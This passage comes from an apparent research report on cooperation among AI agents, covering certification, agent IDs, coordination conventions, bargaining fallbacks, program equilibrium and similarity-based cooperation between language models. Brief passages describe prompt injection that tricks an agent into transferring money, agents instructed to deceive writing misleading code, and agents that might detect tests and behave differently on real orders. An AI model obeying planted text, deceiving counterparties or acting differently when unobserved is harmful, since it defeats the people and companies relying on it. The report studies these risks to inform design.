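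An entry fee would let customers trust newcomers, but a fee large enough to deter a rich manufacturer might shut out a small workshop. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each player one pseudonym per market, which the player cannot replace. They compare the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The player puts a new name inside, and an intermediary checks the player's identity, confirms that this is a first request and signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the name, which the intermediary never sees. Other players then know that the name is the player's only one in that market, but not whose it is. The method still depends on somebody verifying real identities, and the intermediary might guess who is behind a name that appears right after a request.

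### Website seals that attracted the wrong sites

A certificate doesn't help if untrustworthy parties can get it as easily as trustworthy ones. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested this on TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. He compared its members with other popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems signed up for emails and installed downloads to see which sites sent spam or spyware. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

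| | With a TRUSTe seal | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share trustworthy | 94.6% | 97.5% |

Edelman found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones (5.4% against 2.5%). A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less for displaying it. The pattern remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and site type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

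Edelman blames weak checks and bad incentives. TRUSTe relied largely on sites' self-assessments, and the sites it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. A dubious site also had more to gain from a seal than a famous site that visitors already trusted.

TRUSTe (2006) had rejected his conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe's rules covered privacy and did not restrict adware or the number of emails a site sent. Visitors who took the seal as a general sign of honesty were still misled, and a company might misread an agent's certificate in the same way.

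Only 3 of the 287 sites with a competing seal, BBBOnLine, were untrustworthy. The sample is too small to show convincingly that its members were better than average, but they clearly weren't as bad as TRUSTe's. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, which caused a backlog, and it later stopped accepting new ones. This is discouraging for agents, whose developers may change the model or the tools every few weeks.

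Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for negligent mistakes, publishing complaints about certified sites, vetting applicants more strictly and putting certifiers under government oversight. Liability looks the most useful for agents, because it would give certifiers a reason to keep checking after collecting their fee.

### Privacy, stolen IDs and targeting

An ID that helps a manufacturer recognise a customer can also help others track that customer. Services could compare records of the same ID, much as advertisers use cookies, and work out what a person buys and reads. *IDs for AI Systems* also warns that services might rank users by their records and unfairly turn some away. Companies ordering chairs lose little privacy because they usually exchange names anyway, but the loss could be serious for someone using an agent to ask about an illness.

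Disclosing less reduces the risk. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes agents that reveal only the attributes each check requires. The purchasing agent could show that the retailer authorised this order without revealing its other suppliers or its annual spending limit.

A thief who obtains the private key as well as the ID can place orders in the retailer's name, and the logs will attribute the orders to the retailer. For this reason, *IDs for AI Systems* recommends that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive evidence. Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen token.

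Chan and colleagues add that leaked logs could help attackers choose targets. An attacker who learns that a valuable agent visits a certain price-comparison site every morning can plant text there that tricks the agent into transferring money, a technique called prompt injection.

Because of these risks, *IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. Under its proposal, services could restrict agents without IDs, for example by limiting how many requests they make, but not exclude them altogether, since that could lock out people who run their own agents.

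### What developers disclose now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents, with 31 December 2025 as the cutoff for inclusion. It records 45 pieces of information about each agent, taken from public sources and correspondence with developers. The researchers did not test the agents, and the companies gave substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 entries.

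| What the Index found | Agents |
|---|---|
| Supports MCP | 20 of 30 |
| Supports A2A | 6 of 30 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 of 30 |
| Publishes stable technical identifiers that websites can check | 7 of 30 |
| Signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 of 30 |
| No published internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 |

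Developers had published nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. According to the AI Agent Index website, only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Some developers will have published more since the cutoff. Developers may also have run tests without publishing them, but a counterparty can't base a decision on those.

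Some agents look like human visitors to websites. Six explicitly presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI search company Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Any website can check the signature against a published key to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent. If the retailer used this agent to order the chairs, the manufacturer could verify which product had sent the order, but would need other evidence that the retailer had authorised it.

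## How shared conventions reduce divergence between separately built agents

A manufacturer that has checked who ordered the chairs can still deliver them on the wrong day if its agent reads 05/06 as 5 June and the buyer's agent meant 6 May. This can happen even when both agents are genuine, thoroughly tested and built to complete the deal. They lack a convention, which is a choice among equally good options that works only if everybody makes the same one.

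### Perfect scores with copies, failures with strangers

Suppose one developer trains a buying agent and a selling agent together, and the pair settles on writing dates with the day first. A second developer does the same, but its pair settles on putting the month first. In a deal for chairs, each side earns 2 if the chairs arrive on the right day and 0 if they don't.

| Payoffs (buyer, seller) | Seller from developer 1 (day first) | Seller from developer 2 (month first) |
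|---|---|---|
| Buyer from developer 1 (day first) | (2,2) | (0,0) |
| Buyer from developer 2 (month first) | (0,0) | (2,2) |

Each developer tests only its own pair of agents and sees a perfect score of 2. If training is equally likely to produce either convention, agents from different developers will match half the time and earn 1 on average. With ten equally good conventions, they would earn 0.2 on average, but each developer's own tests would still give 2.

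In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff against any opponent, but it offers no such guarantee in a coordination game. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can therefore build a strong agent for a game like chess without considering who it will play.

Their driving experiment reproduces the problem. Two language models with different national driving rules blocked an ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations. The experimenters fine-tuned each model on one country's rules, using questions and answers written by GPT-4 and reviewed by people. In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road, and each model chose an action for its car, such as moving to the right lane or maintaining speed. A simulation counted as a failure if the two cars' moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

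The comparison models, which failed far less often, had no fine-tuning. Two cars fine-tuned on the same country's rules would have made a better comparison, because fine-tuning may itself have made the models worse drivers. Hammond and colleagues also warn that the experiment leaves out the complex sensors and continuous steering of real cars. The experiment still shows why drivers need a rule in advance, since two cars have little time to negotiate one when an ambulance is behind them.

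### Other-Play trains agents for unfamiliar partners

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without practicing together first. Hu, Lerer and colleagues at Facebook AI Research tried to achieve this through training. Their 2020 paper, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrates the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

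Agents trained together in the usual way, called self-play, settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1. Nothing distinguishes those nine, so two agents from separate training runs choose the same one only a ninth of the time and earn about 0.11 on average. They would do much better to choose the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one both can pick out.

Other-Play finds such choices by randomly relabelling, during training, whatever is interchangeable under the game's rules. It maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ, where *J* is the score and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies. A strategy that depends on the label "lever 3" scores badly because the same lever may have a different number for the partner.

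Other-Play was tested on Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and give each other hints about colours and numbers. The colours are interchangeable under the rules, so Other-Play shuffles them. The maximum score is 25.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
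| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained by ordinary self-play developed private codes. One agent gave a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but a new partner took the same hint as a signal to play the second card. Other-Play removed most such codes, but an agent could still use any colour hint to mean "play the fifth card", because shuffling the colours doesn't affect that code. The extra task, predicting whether a card was safe to play, helped more than Other-Play alone, although researchers designed it specifically for Hanabi.

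Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. This result is encouraging, but the test was small and used only one type of game.

Other-Play also needs a convention. Hu and colleagues ask which training method independent developers should agree on, and in their Hanabi tests both agents had always trained by the same method. Someone must also specify which features are interchangeable. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed that Other-Play can find several equally good strategies that don't work together, and has no consistent way to choose among them. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the result was optimal for the problem as they had formalised it. But researchers had wanted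 to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the formal problem was the wrong one.

Language models have since made the problem easier by letting agents talk before they act. Hammond and colleagues expect failures mainly where agents must decide in a split second or where communication takes too many resources.

### Two fair ways to divide the same deal

Agreeing on a convention is harder when each option favours a different party. Suppose the retailer prefers to receive all 400 chairs in one delivery, while the manufacturer prefers to send two half-loads. If the agents insist on different plans, there is no deal. The payoffs below come from a game in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021).

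| Plan | Retailer's gain | Manufacturer's gain | Total | Smaller gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large delivery | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Two half-loads | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises total gain chooses the large delivery. One that wants the worse-off party to do as well as possible chooses the half-loads, which here also divide the gains equally. John Nash proposed maximising the product of the gains, which favours the coin toss. All these principles are impartial, in that swapping the two companies' names would not change the recommendation.

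Stastny and colleagues call a clash between such principles normative disagreement. It differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma because neither agent gains by cheating. Both prefer either plan to no deal, but they can still fail to agree because each holds out for a result it was built to treat as fair. In the table, each company does best under a different principle, so developers might well choose principles that suit their customers.

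A payment can sometimes settle the matter. If the retailer pays the manufacturer 1.5 to accept the large delivery, both end up with 2.5, which satisfies all three principles. But the retailer's agent has to know how much the half-loads are worth to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer has a reason to exaggerate that value.

Stastny and colleagues trained simple agents in four games to see what happens when agents with different principles meet. Separately trained agents typically cooperated in two social dilemmas with one obvious cooperative outcome. In two bargaining games, their scores fell slightly when they followed the same principle and sharply when they followed different ones. In one game, some agents treated a partner's attempt at a fairer split as cheating and punished it.

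The researchers then gave each agent a list of acceptable principles. If its partner seemed to be following a different principle, the agent picked again from its own list, and it punished only behaviour that looked like real cheating. In the repeated version of the delivery game, agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common.

The drawback of this flexibility is that an agent that accepts either principle will follow whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. The agents in these experiments also knew each other's payoffs, so the results probably overstate how well a list would work between two companies that keep their costs secret.

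### Conventions can form without a standard

Groups of agents sometimes settle on a convention by themselves, as Agora's agents did when they shared their protocol documents. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) studied repeated interactions among language models that remembered earlier encounters. The models converged on conventions, and the group could favour a particular one even when its members showed no preference in their first interaction. This bias came from the different memories that agents built up by communicating. It persisted when the experimenters changed the prompt or the labels of the options, and also appeared in models without fine-tuning.

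A developer who tests one agent alone could therefore miss a bias that appears only when many agents interact. The result also gives little reason to assume that the most popular convention is the best.

A small group that refuses to change may be able to replace an established convention. A simple model shows how. Suppose every agent writes the day first, and in each round uses whichever order at least two of its last three partners used. A committed group, with a share *m* of a large population, then starts writing the month first and never switches. If a share *y* of all agents currently writes the month first, the chance that at least two of three partners did so is 3*y*² − 2*y*³. The share in the next round is therefore

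*m* + (1 − *m*)(3*y*² − 2*y*³).

When the committed group makes up 10% of the population, the share writing the month first settles at about 17%. If the group exceeds one ninth, or about 11%, the share grows until everybody writes the month first. Language models don't follow this exact rule, so their tipping point could be much higher or lower. But a company that runs a ninth of the agents in a market might considerably influence how the others behave.

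A written standard makes this harder, because agents that follow a published rule don't need to copy their recent partners. The committed group would have to persuade whoever writes the standard, which at least happens more openly.

### What a standard could settle

For the chair order, a standard might contain four kinds of clause. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Clause | Example | Evidence |
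|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Delivery date" means the day the chairs reach the loading dock, written as year, month, day | Experiments have reproduced the misunderstandings, and simple fixes have repaired similar ones |
| Rule for dividing gains | Choose the plan with the more equal gains, unless both companies prefer another rule | Sharing a principle helped in small simulated games |
| Fallback | If talks fail, the manufacturer delivers half the chairs on Thursday | Mathematical proofs and calculations on random games |
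| Escalation | After five rejected offers, the agents contact a person at each company | Proposal only |

The vocabulary must connect words to actions as well as to other words. Hammond and colleagues note that agents may use different interfaces to the same tools, so they need a shared understanding of what each will do in response to a phrase. For example, "hold the lorry" could mean reserving it in the booking system or just making a note.

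A rule for dividing gains can be useful without settling what fairness is. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between payoffs of (15,10) and (1,11). The second has a smaller total, is less equal and leaves the worse-off party with less, so no impartial principle would favour it. A standard could rule out a demand for (1,11) and still leave open the choice between one large delivery and two half-loads.

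Escalation is useful when a mistake would be serious and there is time to ask. It would not have helped the cars in front of the ambulance. The clause must also specify what happens if nobody answers. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes an extreme case in its research agenda on AI bargaining. Developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills everyone who could give it. The system can no longer adopt a change that would have made further conflict less destructive. For chairs, applying the fallback after 24 hours would probably be enough.

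### A fallback that leaves neither side worse off

A fallback can backfire by changing how the agents bargain. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows how to avoid this. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if the parties can be sure of that without predicting how their representatives will play.

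In one example, two countries claim the same desert, and each sends a representative who can either demand the land or yield. If both demand it, the countries go to war.

| What the representatives do | Payoffs by default | Payoffs with the safe improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | (−3,−3) | (1,1) |
| Only the first demands | (2,0) | (2,0) |
| Only the second demands | (0,2) | (0,2) |
| Both yield | (1,1) | (1,1) |

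The countries agree to leave their armies at home, so a clash now gives them 1 each. But if the representatives cared about that improvement, they would bargain differently. Against a representative who demands, demanding would earn 1 and yielding 0. Against one who yields, demanding would earn 2 and yielding 1. Both would therefore always demand and get 1 each, and a country that would otherwise have won the desert would be worse off because of the agreement.

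To prevent this, each country instructs its representative to treat a clash as if it were still worth −3, for example by paying the representative accordingly. The representatives then face the same choices as before and should make the same demands, so only the result of a clash changes. Each country gives this instruction on condition that the other does too, because otherwise the other could gain by sending its army against an undefended neighbour.

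The benefit depends on how often the representatives would otherwise clash. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash in one of every 16 games on average. The improvement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Even without knowing these probabilities, the countries can see that the improvement won't leave either of them worse off.

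In the chair example, the two companies could agree that the manufacturer will deliver half the order if both agents insist on their own delivery plans. Each agent would have to bargain as though the clash still meant that no chairs would be delivered. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, a 2024 paper, describes a related method called renegotiation. The agents' programs first work out what their ordinary strategies would produce, then replace that result with a better one only if those strategies would have failed to coordinate.

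*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains that two parties that each expect the other to back down will both reject a coin toss, because each thinks it would win without one. A safe improvement avoids this dispute because it leaves any outcome short of a clash unchanged.

The guarantee depends on the assumptions that the representatives never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same strategic structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider these assumptions very mild. They seem less likely to hold for language models, which might bargain differently when told in a prompt that the disaster is only pretend.

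Companies could also undermine the fallback before talks begin. If a manufacturer knows a clash will do little damage, it might give its agent more aggressive instructions, much as people with insurance may take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers rules that require an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side accepts the fallback. It is still unclear which version of that rule companies would need.

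The parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes and calculated how often a safe improvement existed. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements substantially more common under their method, but it also tended to make agreeing on one harder. A standard could help by naming one improvement in advance.

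None of those calculations involved AI agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models make commitments that would rule out such a fallback. In its informal experience, models mostly reason poorly about the idea.

### Unfair conventions and a menu of rules

A shared convention can favour whoever wrote it. A standard that always chooses the more equal split gives the retailer 2 from the delivery when it could have had 4, while one that always chooses the larger total gives the manufacturer 1 when it could have had 2. Once everyone follows a rule, a company that abandons it on its own will fail to reach deals, even if most companies would prefer a different rule. This is one of several ways an industry can become locked in to a poor standard.

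A standard could offer several rules and a default. Each agent would list the rules it accepts, and two agents would use a rule that appears on both lists. Two companies could then adopt a new rule without waiting for the rest of the industry. Experiments by Stastny and colleagues support the basic idea, although they tested lists of principles inside simple agents, not a published standard with a default.

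The default rule needs care because it lets the party it favours block every alternative. If the standard imposes equal gains whenever the lists don't overlap, the manufacturer loses nothing by refusing every other rule, and the retailer still gets 2 however many alternatives it offers.

Refusing makes less sense if the companies choose one rule for many deals. Suppose half of their future deals look like the one above, and in the other half the positions are reversed, so that the plan with the larger total gives the retailer 1 and the manufacturer 4. Each company would then average 2.5 a deal by maximising the total, compared with 2 under equal gains. Both would do better to leave the default, provided each can trust the other's agent to follow the rule in deals where the other company receives only 1.

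## What agents can achieve if they can verify each other's decision rules

A retailer would worry less about an overbooked lorry if it could read the decision rule of the manufacturer's agent. Each company could then make its cooperation depend on the other agent's rule. The payoffs of the delivery game would stay the same. Each company would get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it would get 3 and the other 0.

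### A program that cooperates only with its copy

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which players submit computer programs that act for them and can read each other's text before acting. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of such a game. If a retailer and a manufacturer each submitted a program to handle a delivery, the programs would be in equilibrium when neither company could gain by submitting a different one if the other kept its own.

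Tennenholtz's solution is a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. When both companies submit it, both earn 2. A company that submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable in a single encounter, without a court or escrow account to enforce it.

Mutual defection is stable too. If the manufacturer submits a program that always defects, the retailer can't do better than defect as well. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, no matter how much the programs can see of each other.

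Lopsided deals can also be stable. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between AI systems, gives an example in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). One party always cooperates, the other cooperates 60% of the time, and each party's program defects if the other's departs from this arrangement. In the delivery game, the first party would earn 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first has no reason to depart, because it would then earn only 1. Two companies that can read each other's programs therefore still need a convention for choosing among the possible deals.

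The copy test fails when two developers write the same rule in different words. One might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate; otherwise defect", and the other "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". The two rules are equivalent, but the texts don't match, so both programs defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even changing a comment, which has no effect on what a program does, would be enough to make them defect.

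A standards body could publish one program for everyone to copy, which might work for a narrow job. But any company that fixed a bug in its copy would lose the cooperation of every company that hadn't yet made the same fix. Looser comparisons make cheating easier. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

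### Proving that the other program will cooperate

In 2014, Bárász and co-authors replaced the comparison of program texts with a search for a proof. As Oesterheld (2022) describes it in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, their program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Differences in spaces and comments no longer matter, because they don't affect what can be proved. The program also never cooperates with a defector, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

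When two of these programs meet, they seem to be stuck in a circle, because the retailer's program must first find a proof about the manufacturer's program, which must first find a proof about the retailer's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. Suppose both companies submit the same program, and let *P* be the statement "this program cooperates with its copy".

1. The program cooperates whenever it finds a proof of *P*. The code alone therefore shows that if *P* has a proof, *P* is true.
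2. Löb's theorem says that a system which can prove "if *P* has a proof, *P* is true" can also prove *P*.
3. A proof of *P* therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. Critch later showed that the argument still works when each program checks only proofs up to a certain length, provided both limits are high enough. The two programs can have different limits.

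Critch, Dennis and Russell proposed a variant that is easier to follow. The program looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the other program will too. When it meets a copy of itself, "it cooperates" and "the other program cooperates" mean the same thing, so the proof is short.

Changing the statement that the programs try to prove can reverse the result. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect, although its rule looks more trusting than the one used by Bárász and co-authors. The two rules are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, so the same logic leads the copies to prove that they will defect. When the program meets the one by Bárász and co-authors, with the same limit on proof length, it cooperates and the other defects, so it would earn 0 in the delivery game. A standard based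 on proofs would have to specify which statement the programs try to prove.

### Running the other program and copying its choice

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Running the network is much easier. The manufacturer's program could run the retailer's and copy its choice. But if both programs did this, each would keep starting simulations of the other and neither would ever finish.

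Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability *e*, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each layer of simulation has probability *e* of being the last. The innermost program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that choice, and so on up to the top, so the two programs always cooperate.

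A defector could try to profit from the immediate cooperation. Suppose the manufacturer uses Oesterheld's program and the retailer's program defects with probability *p*. The manufacturer's program cooperates immediately with probability *e*. With probability 1 − *e* it copies the retailer's simulated choice, which is to cooperate with probability 1 − *p*. Its overall probability of cooperating is

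*q* = *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*(1 − *e*).

In the delivery game, a company starts from 1, loses 1 if it cooperates and gains 2 if the other company cooperates. The retailer can therefore expect

1 − (1 − *p*) + 2*q* = *p* + 2 − 2*p*(1 − *e*) = 2 − *p*(1 − 2*e*).

If *e* is below 1/2, then 1 − 2*e* is positive and any defection lowers the retailer's payoff. At *e* = 0.1, a retailer that always defects earns 1.2, compared with 2 for cooperating. At *e* = 0.6, it would earn 2.2, so cooperation would collapse.

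How high *e* can be before defecting becomes the better choice depends on how much cooperating benefits the other party. If the benefit is 2, a defector saves 1 but loses 2(1 − *e*) on average, because the other program copies its move with probability 1 − *e*. In Oesterheld's 2022 note the benefit is 3, so *e* can be as high as 2/3.

A lower *e* gives a defector less to exploit but requires more computation. A chain of simulations contains 1/*e* runs on average, which is 10 at *e* = 0.1 and 100 at *e* = 0.01. These runs take very little computation for a short program but could take a lot if each one is a long negotiation by a language model.

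Adding a haulier to the deal causes a worse problem, because each program now has two others to simulate. Each run starts 2(1 − *e*) new simulations on average. For any *e* below 1/2 this is more than one, and the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines the number of layers of simulation. Every simulated program is then closer to the last layer than the program that runs it, so the process stops. With this change, programs can sustain cooperation in three-party games that the 2018 version can't handle. The companies would need a source of random numbers that they all trust, which a shared service could provide.

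Two developers' programs can cooperate without using the same method. Oesterheld proved in a 2022 note that his simulating program and three proof-based programs all cooperate with one another if *e* is low enough. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of them. Companies could therefore agree on a standard for how programs get access to each other without agreeing on the code.

### Language models that write programs for each other

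In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can understand programs of this kind. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. For each one, a model read the code and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct. It still scored 84.2% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with random strings, so it wasn't relying much on labels such as "tit for tat". Models did worse on strategies that involve chance, which would include Oesterheld's. The question was also fairly easy, since a program can cooperate with a perfect cooperator for ten rounds and still cheat a more realistic opponent.

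In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played ten-round games against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code while it ran. The agents then saw the code and the results and wrote new programs. This happened ten times in each run, with ten runs for every pairing. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

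The researchers gave the agents one of three instructions:

- maximise your score;
- maximise your score cooperatively, without deceiving or harming the opponent;
- maximise your score, using deception where it helps.

GPT-4o then judged each program's purpose. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's previous program and sometimes copied its good ideas. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints (code that appeared designed mainly to mislead) with any frequency. One deceptive agent wrote a Coin Game program that listed its own possible moves, simulated the opponent's reply to each and chose the move that led to the best score.

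Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, although both they and the plain score-maximisers took some advantage of the cooperative agents. In simulations where successful types became more common, plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

These results are limited evidence about the effect of readable code, because each game lasted ten rounds and a program could punish defection just by remembering it. The programs read their opponent's code most in the first of the ten matches and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they gradually became simpler and ended up close to tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move. A version with only one round per game, or a comparison group that couldn't see any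 code, would show more clearly what transparency added. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at both reading code and hiding tricks in it.

### The gap between readable code and a neural network

The strategies in the benchmark averaged 76 lines of code, short enough for a person to read quickly. A language model's decisions come from a huge number of numerical weights, and publishing the weights would not give a customer a rule to read. The decisions also depend on the prompt, which might contain a secret instruction for the sales agent to double-book the lorry for small customers.

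Duclaux and colleagues model programs that see only part of the truth about each other. If both parties can always change how their own programs behave without changing what the other party sees, the outcomes of the pure equilibria are exactly those of the original game. In the delivery game, both companies would go back to defecting and earning 1. A disclosure can support cooperation only if a change in the agent's behaviour would change what the other party sees. If the retailer sees only the name of the model, the disclosure fails this test, because the manufacturer can change its secret prompt without changing the name.

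The same condition helps compare three ways to verify an agent. Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a chip about the software it is running. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In a behavioural test, somebody gives the agent sample orders and records what it does.

| Method | What the retailer could learn | What could still go wrong |
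|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The sales agent runs the model and the code that the manufacturer named | The model double-books the lorry anyway, or follows a prompt that the statement doesn't cover |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model produced a particular answer, although the model and prompt stay secret | The model gives a different answer to the next order |
| Behavioural test | The agent held the lorry in every test | The agent recognises a real order and behaves differently |

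Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can both rule out a swapped model, but neither shows the retailer what the genuine model will do on Thursday, because confirming a model's identity doesn't show how it will behave.

A behavioural test measures what matters, but only in the cases somebody tried. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests can deter cheating only if the agent can't distinguish a test from a real interaction. Simulation has the same weakness. Oesterheld's program works because the simulated program can't detect that it is in a simulation. But a sales agent with access to the manufacturer's booking system could probably check whether an order was real.

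Companies might do better to keep the important decision out of the neural network. The language models could negotiate in ordinary words, while a short program controls the lorry booking. Once a customer has confirmed, this program might prevent anyone from assigning the lorry to another order without the customer's consent. The retailer could read the program, and attestation would become much more useful because it could confirm that only this program controls the booking. The lorry could still break down, and a dishonest dispatcher could send it elsewhere by telephone.

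### Cooperation between similar models

An agent that can't read its counterparty's decision rule might still know that the two usually decide alike. Suppose both agents in the delivery game intend to defect and earn 1 each. The retailer's agent considers cooperating instead, and believes that the manufacturer's agent would make the same switch with probability *b*. By switching, the retailer's agent would earn 2 with probability *b* and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2*b*, which is more than 1 if *b* is above 1/2.

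Oesterheld's simulating program leads to the same threshold, since it copies its counterparty with probability 1 − *e*, and cooperation is stable when that probability is above 1/2. But his program responds to the other party's choice, whereas two similar agents make similar choices without either responding to the other. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should take this similarity into account when choosing. Evidential decision theory treats an agent's own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do, so it can recommend cooperation. Causal decision theory recommends defection, because the agent's choice doesn't affect the other's.

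Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after telling each that its similarity to the other player was some figure between 0% and 100%. They collected ten answers for each setting. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

| Model | What happened as the stated similarity rose |
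|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated in 70% of answers at a similarity of 80%, then returned to defecting |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more at higher scores |

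The models' written reasoning suggests that most were still pursuing their own interests. They argued throughout for maximising their own payoff and rarely appealed to the good of both players. At high scores, many reasoned that a similar player would reach the same conclusion. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, so it defected even at a score of 100%.

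The scores in this first test had no basis. Kundu and colleagues next told five of the models where a score supposedly came from. Seven of the sources were existing tests of matters such as moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge. The other two were die rolls and coin tosses, which cannot predict how anybody will play. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to random scores much as they did for the meaningful tests, while GPT defected whatever the source. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly discounted the random scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score reached 100%.

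Small changes in wording also affected cooperation. Some models cooperated much less when the same information was expressed as differences instead of similarities. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

The researchers then calculated real similarity scores, either by comparing two models' answers directly or by showing one model the other's answers and reasoning and asking it to judge how similar they were. The same five models played each other using these scores. In this game, mutual defection earns 1 and mutual cooperation earns 2.

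| Source of the score | Average payoff, answers compared directly | Average payoff, models judge each other |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Puzzles in decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

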